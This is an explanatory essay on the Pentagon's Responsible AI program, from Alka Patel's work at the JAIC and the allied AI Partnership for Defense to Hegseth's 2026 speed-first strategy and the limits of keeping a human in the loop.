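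Removing Claude was also slow. The 180 days ran out at the beginning of September. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the DoD was still moving its classified work to other models on 11 September and expected to finish by October. Patel had argued that buyers need a plan for what happens to an AI tool after they buy it. Such a plan should include how to do without the tool.

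The Pentagon has since written standard contract terms for AI. On 20 October 2026 John Tenaglia, who heads its contracting policy, sent buyers templates for enforcing President Trump's rules that language models be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Harper (2026) described three of them in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. In one, the office that needs the model chooses which transparency requirements apply. Another lists the documents for bidders to submit, and the third supplies wording for the contract. Buyers may adapt the language to the risk of each purchase, but they must comply with the rules.

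These templates closely resemble what Patel's pilot was supposed to lead to, though for different principles. Trump signed the underlying order in July 2025, and the DoD took about 15 months to turn it into contract language. The new rules are still not easy to apply. An attachment to Tenaglia's memorandum warns that buyers will usually get less information from contractors further removed from the model's developer, which is another form of the third-party problem Patel described.

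### The AI Partnership for Defense

Allies pose a different problem because the Pentagon cannot bind them by contract as it does suppliers. Suppose an allied navy's AI model labels a ship as hostile, and the ally passes that label to an American commander, who is responsible for deciding what to do. The records that would show how much to trust the model, if they exist, are in the ally's defense ministry.

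In response, the JAIC set up a regular meeting called the AI Partnership for Defense. It was first held on 15 and 16 September 2020, with delegations from the United States and 12 other countries. Seven were European (the United Kingdom, France, Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Finland and Estonia), and the other five were Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Israel. The JAIC (2020) reported that the delegations discussed how to define ethical principles for military AI and how to build them into the development of systems.

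Patel said that some of the allied countries already had their own principles and others were still writing them. She told Harper in *U.S. Military Wants to Bring Allies into AI Fold* that there had been "alignment in terms of the need for democratic values" and norms in how the countries design and use AI. She also asked "how do we again align on interoperability of principles?" and wanted to explore whether the allies could agree on "specific tools or processes".

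Her question was more important than the agreement she reported, because thirteen democracies that had accepted an invitation to discuss ethics were already likely to support democratic values. It would have been much harder, and more useful, to agree that every member would fill in the same model card, or run the same tests before connecting a system to a shared network.

The meetings continued, and the group grew to 16 members when Germany, the Netherlands and Singapore joined.

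| Meeting | Main topic | Members |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Ethical principles | 13 |
| January 2021 | Getting data ready for AI | 13 |
| May 2021 | Recruiting and training a workforce | 16 |
| October 2021, hosted by the United Kingdom | Governance | 16 |
| October 2024, the tenth meeting | Carrying out Responsible AI | 16 |

Stephanie Culberson, who led the JAIC's international work, shared Patel's wider idea of interoperability. In the JAIC's *DoD Joint AI Center Facilitates Third International AI Dialogue for Defense* (2021), she said that interoperability "goes beyond technical cooperation" and requires "a shared ethical framework".

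The partnership did not create a binding framework of this kind. The JAIC called it a forum for discussing "respective policies, approaches, challenges, and solutions", and its public accounts of the meetings mention no commitments by members. After the fourth meeting, held three weeks after Patel left, Lieutenant General Michael Groen, Shanahan's successor as director, said in JAIC's *DoD Joint AI Center participates in the fourth International AI Dialogue* that "There is not one size fits all". He thought the Americans could listen to how other countries governed AI and apply what they learned to their own system.

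These exchanges are still of some use, because a ministry writing its first principles can learn from one that has tried to apply them, and officials may admit failures in a private meeting that they would never put in a treaty. In 2020 the United States had more to share than most countries. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Harper that its military was "far ahead of other countries" in thinking through these problems. But an American commander who receives a label from an ally's model needs to know how that model performed in tests, and attending a meeting does not oblige a member to share those results.

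The tenth meeting, on 28 October 2024, was the first in person. According to CDAO's *In-Person PfD on RAI Ignites Engagement* (2024), members met in Reston, Virginia, for panel discussions and tabletop exercises on putting Responsible AI into practice. They were still working on much the same problem as in 2020, which the Pentagon had not solved internally either.

It is not clear whether the partnership has met since. Hegseth wrote in his January 2026 strategy that the Pentagon would draw on allies' "access, capabilities, investments, and insights", but did not mention the partnership or shared principles.

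## Patel's public arguments on responsibility, speed and human judgment

Patel made most of her public case for the principles between August 2020 and June 2021. Her main claims were that ethics is everyone's job, that it is not meant to slow the military down, and that people should make the final decisions. She gave her first interview in the job to FedScoop in August. Two podcast episodes followed that year. AI Today's *Ethics, Transparency, and AI Policy at the Department of Defense (DoD)* (2020) came out on 25 November, and *Bringing AI to the Joint Force* (2020), from the Army's podcast The Convergence, featured her with two JAIC colleagues on 3 December. In 2021 she mostly spoke at conferences.

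She appears to have published nothing on defense AI since she left in October 2021. Her later answer to MIT Sloan Management Review was about organizations in general. She has given no public sign of what she thinks of the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy, which rejects much of what she argued.

### Ethics as everybody's job

In January 2021, Patel told the JAIC's public affairs office, "Ethics is really everybody's job—not just the technologists." She had said much the same to FedScoop in August 2020, and she returned to the point in her farewell post, according to Potomac Officers Club's *JAIC AI Ethics Chief Alka Patel Steps Down*.

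At a Pentagon symposium in June 2021, Patel and Will Roberts, the center's head of acquisition, held a panel discussion on how to bring in experts from the social sciences, humanities and law, according to JAIC's *2021 DoD AI Symposium* (2021). An engineer can measure how often a model mistakes farm trucks for military vehicles, but it may take someone who knows the region to point out that the local militia also drives farm trucks.

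A job that everyone is responsible for may not get done. If a model picks out the wrong truck, the developer may truthfully say that someone else supplied the test data, the tester that the model met its requirements, and the commander that the testers approved it.

After Patel left, Pentagon officials said they were recruiting a replacement but would not say whether anyone was doing her job in the meantime, according to Nextgov's *DOD Searches for a Responsible AI Lead as the Conflict Landscape Evolves* (2021). The press secretary, John Kirby, said only that there was "a team of experts".

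Five years later the problem had spread to a far more consequential program, the Maven Smart System, which is the military's main AI platform for command and intelligence. By November 2026 the DoD had renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office's website now named only its top two officials. Spokespersons would not say who ran Maven. Someone may well be in charge of it, but soldiers, suppliers and members of Congress cannot hold that person responsible without knowing who it is.

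Patel's partial answer was to ask also for "governance structures for escalation and decisioning", an agreed way to send a hard problem up to someone who can settle it. In her memorandum, Hicks later told each office to name its council representative in writing. The responsible principle itself puts the duty on people within a chain of command. Heather Roff, the principles' main author, explained it in WBUR's *Why the Pentagon wants AI without guardrails* (2026) by saying nobody would blame a rock for falling off a mountain.

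Everyone can have a duty to notice problems while one person has the duty to decide how to respond. The military already works this way in other dangerous jobs. Any sailor who sees a hazard on an aircraft carrier's flight deck can call a halt, but a particular officer runs the deck. Patel's program trained people to recognize problems, but the committees around it could not stop a system when somebody found one.

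### Whether ethics slows the military down

"Ethics is not meant to be an obstacle or slow things down," Patel told FedScoop in August 2020. She acknowledged that it might seem like an obstacle if America's rivals put fewer limits on their military AI. She and others at the JAIC also worried about a worldwide escalation of autonomy in lethal weapons.

Taken literally, her claim is only about what ethics is *meant* to do. Harms analysis and extra tests take time. She made a better argument on 28 April 2021, in an online panel at George Washington University. "We are there at the very beginning when the problem is being framed," she said, as Brown reported, and she described working out possible harms and choosing tests at that stage. A team that finds a gap in its data in the first month can collect more, but one that finds it after two years may have to retrain the model and repeat all the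 tests.

Rajeev Ronanki of the health insurer Anthem, who was on the same panel, said that when machines learn from poor data at scale, there is "a huge amount of work to go back" and fix it.

At Defense One's online summit in January 2021, Patel gave another reason for starting early. AI systems can decide and act very quickly, so officials wanted ethics built into their design, according to the DoD story on MilitarySpot. An operator cannot stop a system that acts in a fraction of a second, so the designers have to decide beforehand what it may do.

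Early work can save a project time overall, but a rival that skips it may still field its system first. Patel had little answer to this objection in 2020, and by 2026 the secretary of defense had made it the basis of his policy.

### Hegseth's case for speed

Hegseth's January 2026 strategy treats military AI as a race that will last for the foreseeable future. It states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The Department of War strategy turns this into orders:

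- Suppliers' latest models must be available to the forces within 30 days of public release.
- The CDAO must measure how quickly the main AI projects deploy their systems and report the results every month.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive requirements that do not come from statute.
- Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their funding.

Testing and certification are on the strategy's list of possible "blockers", along with contracting and hiring rules. Hegseth told officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war.

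There are serious reasons to move quickly. Commercial models improve so fast that one may be obsolete by the end of a two-year approval process. Hegseth wants operators to try systems in the field and report back within days, so that developers can improve them faster than an enemy can adapt. Laboratory tests will miss some of what those operators find. Soldiers can also die because a better tool arrived late, and those deaths won't appear in any accident investigation.

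Some in industry go further. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, quotes Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, as saying that the West has "empirically lost deterrence" toward China, which he blames on red tape. Palantir built the Maven Smart System, so it has a financial stake in this debate. The Brennan Center worries that reliance on AI reduces people to data points on a screen and could desensitize soldiers to killing.

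Hegseth delivered the message at SpaceX's headquarters in Texas on 12 January. "Speed wins; speed dominates," he said, according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He said the Pentagon would now treat barriers in testing and contracting as "operational risks". He also said "gone are the days of equitable AI" and redefined Responsible AI as "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely and within the laws" that govern the department.

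Truthfulness, security and legality are worth having, but a system could have all three and still lack a defined use, records that an auditor can follow, or an off switch. Hegseth's definition also applies much better to chatbots than to drones.

Hegseth's objection to "equitable" rests on a misunderstanding, if Roff is right about what she wrote. She told WBUR that the principle was about mathematical bias, such as a system that pushes people's pay raises in a direction nobody intended. A model with that bias is not objectively truthful either, so Hegseth also has reason to want the bias found and removed.

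The Pentagon used to argue that using AI responsibly helped it move faster. According to GAO, the Pentagon's 2022 Pathway said that Responsible AI builds trust, which overcomes hesitation and speeds adoption. Hicks had told the June 2021 symposium to treat trust as a strategic asset. More recently, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* called the choice between fast adoption and responsible use "a false dichotomy".

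This argument is plausible, since a pilot who has seen a tool's test results knows when to rely on it, and one who hasn't may leave it switched off. But the DoD has never published figures showing that its more carefully managed projects spread faster. The argument also assumes that people are free to refuse a tool they distrust. Under Hegseth's strategy, funding depends partly on how much people use each system, which gives commanders a reason to use even systems they distrust. The strategy also calls for measuring each system's effect on missions, which would be a much better guide than usage.

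It is unclear what risk Hegseth was accepting, because the strategy does not define "alignment". In AI research, the word means that a system does what people intend, but in an office it can mean that everyone has agreed to a plan. Going ahead without every office's agreement is often sensible, while fielding a weapon that may not do what its operators intend rarely is.

Hegseth is right that ethics reviews tend to leave out the harm caused by delay, but he is wrong to weigh that harm the same way for every use of AI. The strategy covers chatbots for three million staff as well as AI agents for "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Unlike a bad memo, which someone can correct in minutes, a strike on the wrong building is irreversible. The Defense Innovation Board's old idea of sorting uses by risk would give the Pentagon most of the speed Hegseth wants while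 keeping slow checks for the few systems that need them.

### Whether the 2020 principles still apply

The Pentagon does not appear to have formally withdrawn the principles. Hegseth's strategy neither mentions nor repeals them, and GAO still treated them as the basis of Responsible AI in its October 2026 review. But the strategy requires the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with it, and Hegseth said in Texas that his new definition applied "effective immediately".

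When WBUR's host suggested in March 2026 that the principles were no longer active, Roff could not say exactly where they stood. She answered that people at the Pentagon were still discussing Responsible AI and that "equitable" may simply have become a hot-button word.

Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) found a similar gap on autonomous weapons. The strategy does not explicitly rescind the Pentagon's stated preference for "meaningful human control", so commanders might each interpret that preference differently or ignore it.

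A written principle requires program managers to take steps against unintended bias, but the secretary has announced the end of equitable AI. Some managers will probably run the same tests and call them accuracy tests, and others will treat the announcement as permission to skip them.

### The human who makes the final decision

Patel's third claim, also from the August 2020 interview, was that software might show where a model is biased or how well it suits a problem, but the final decision to go ahead would rest with "the humans in the loop", in FedScoop's summary. She was talking about whether and how to use an AI system, and did not promise that a person would approve every shot.

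American policy does not guarantee that either. As Roff explained, the DoD's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior approval and testing, but it allows weapons that select and engage a target without further human intervention. Some missiles already find their own targets. People exercise judgment earlier, when they choose the training data, plan the operation and decide to launch.

The Convergence's notes raise the question of how to make sure that "moral agents" use the tools, and stress that the right people need to operate them. The notes combine the views of Patel, Jane Pinelis and Jacqueline Tame, so the point may not be Patel's own.

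Even the right people tend to trust what a machine produces, which researchers call automation bias. Michael Conlin, the Pentagon's first chief data officer, interviewed in *The Paradox of AI Ethics in Warfare* (Klym, 2021), warned of a "tendency to believe something is correct because the system says so."

If a tool labels 100 vehicles as military and is wrong about 10 of them, an officer who studies every image and catches 80 percent of the errors lets 2 through. If the officer studies only one image in ten and accepts the rest, about 9 errors get through, even though a human still makes the final decision about all 100 vehicles.

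Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argued on the podcast *Responsible Bytes* that military AI is much less reliable than its marketing suggests. A model can score well on a narrow measure of accuracy and still fail in combat because its data is out of date or it works badly with other equipment. Users often cannot see why it produced an answer, which makes a doubtful answer hard to check. If they approve a mistake, their involvement can make it harder to establish who was at fault. Khlaaf calls some of the assurances about these systems "safety theatre".

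Melanie Fink, a law professor who studies how public authorities use AI, treats a human in the loop as a starting point and not a solution, according to Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026). Her critique weakens Patel's claim more than automation bias alone does. Training can teach an officer to be suspicious, but it cannot provide a second source of information or more time to check.

Patel and her colleagues did not think a human was enough either. In May 2021 she said the workforce needed to properly understand the technology and its data, according to MeriTalk's *JAIC's Ethical AI Lead Marks Progress on Operationalizing Principles*. Pinelis wanted software that would "remind the human" when a model did not suit an input. Such warnings help busy officers identify the cases that deserve a closer look.

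Trump's rules for buying language models could help a little. They require models to "acknowledge uncertainty" when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, as Harper reported. But Hegseth's 30-day target for new models makes the officer's job harder, because people learn where a tool fails by working with it, and the next update may make some of that knowledge wrong.

The Pentagon could check whether officers are really making the decisions by recording how often they overrule each tool and reviewing a sample of the cases they approved. If a tool is wrong one time in ten and officers almost never overrule it, they are not making the decision in any useful sense.
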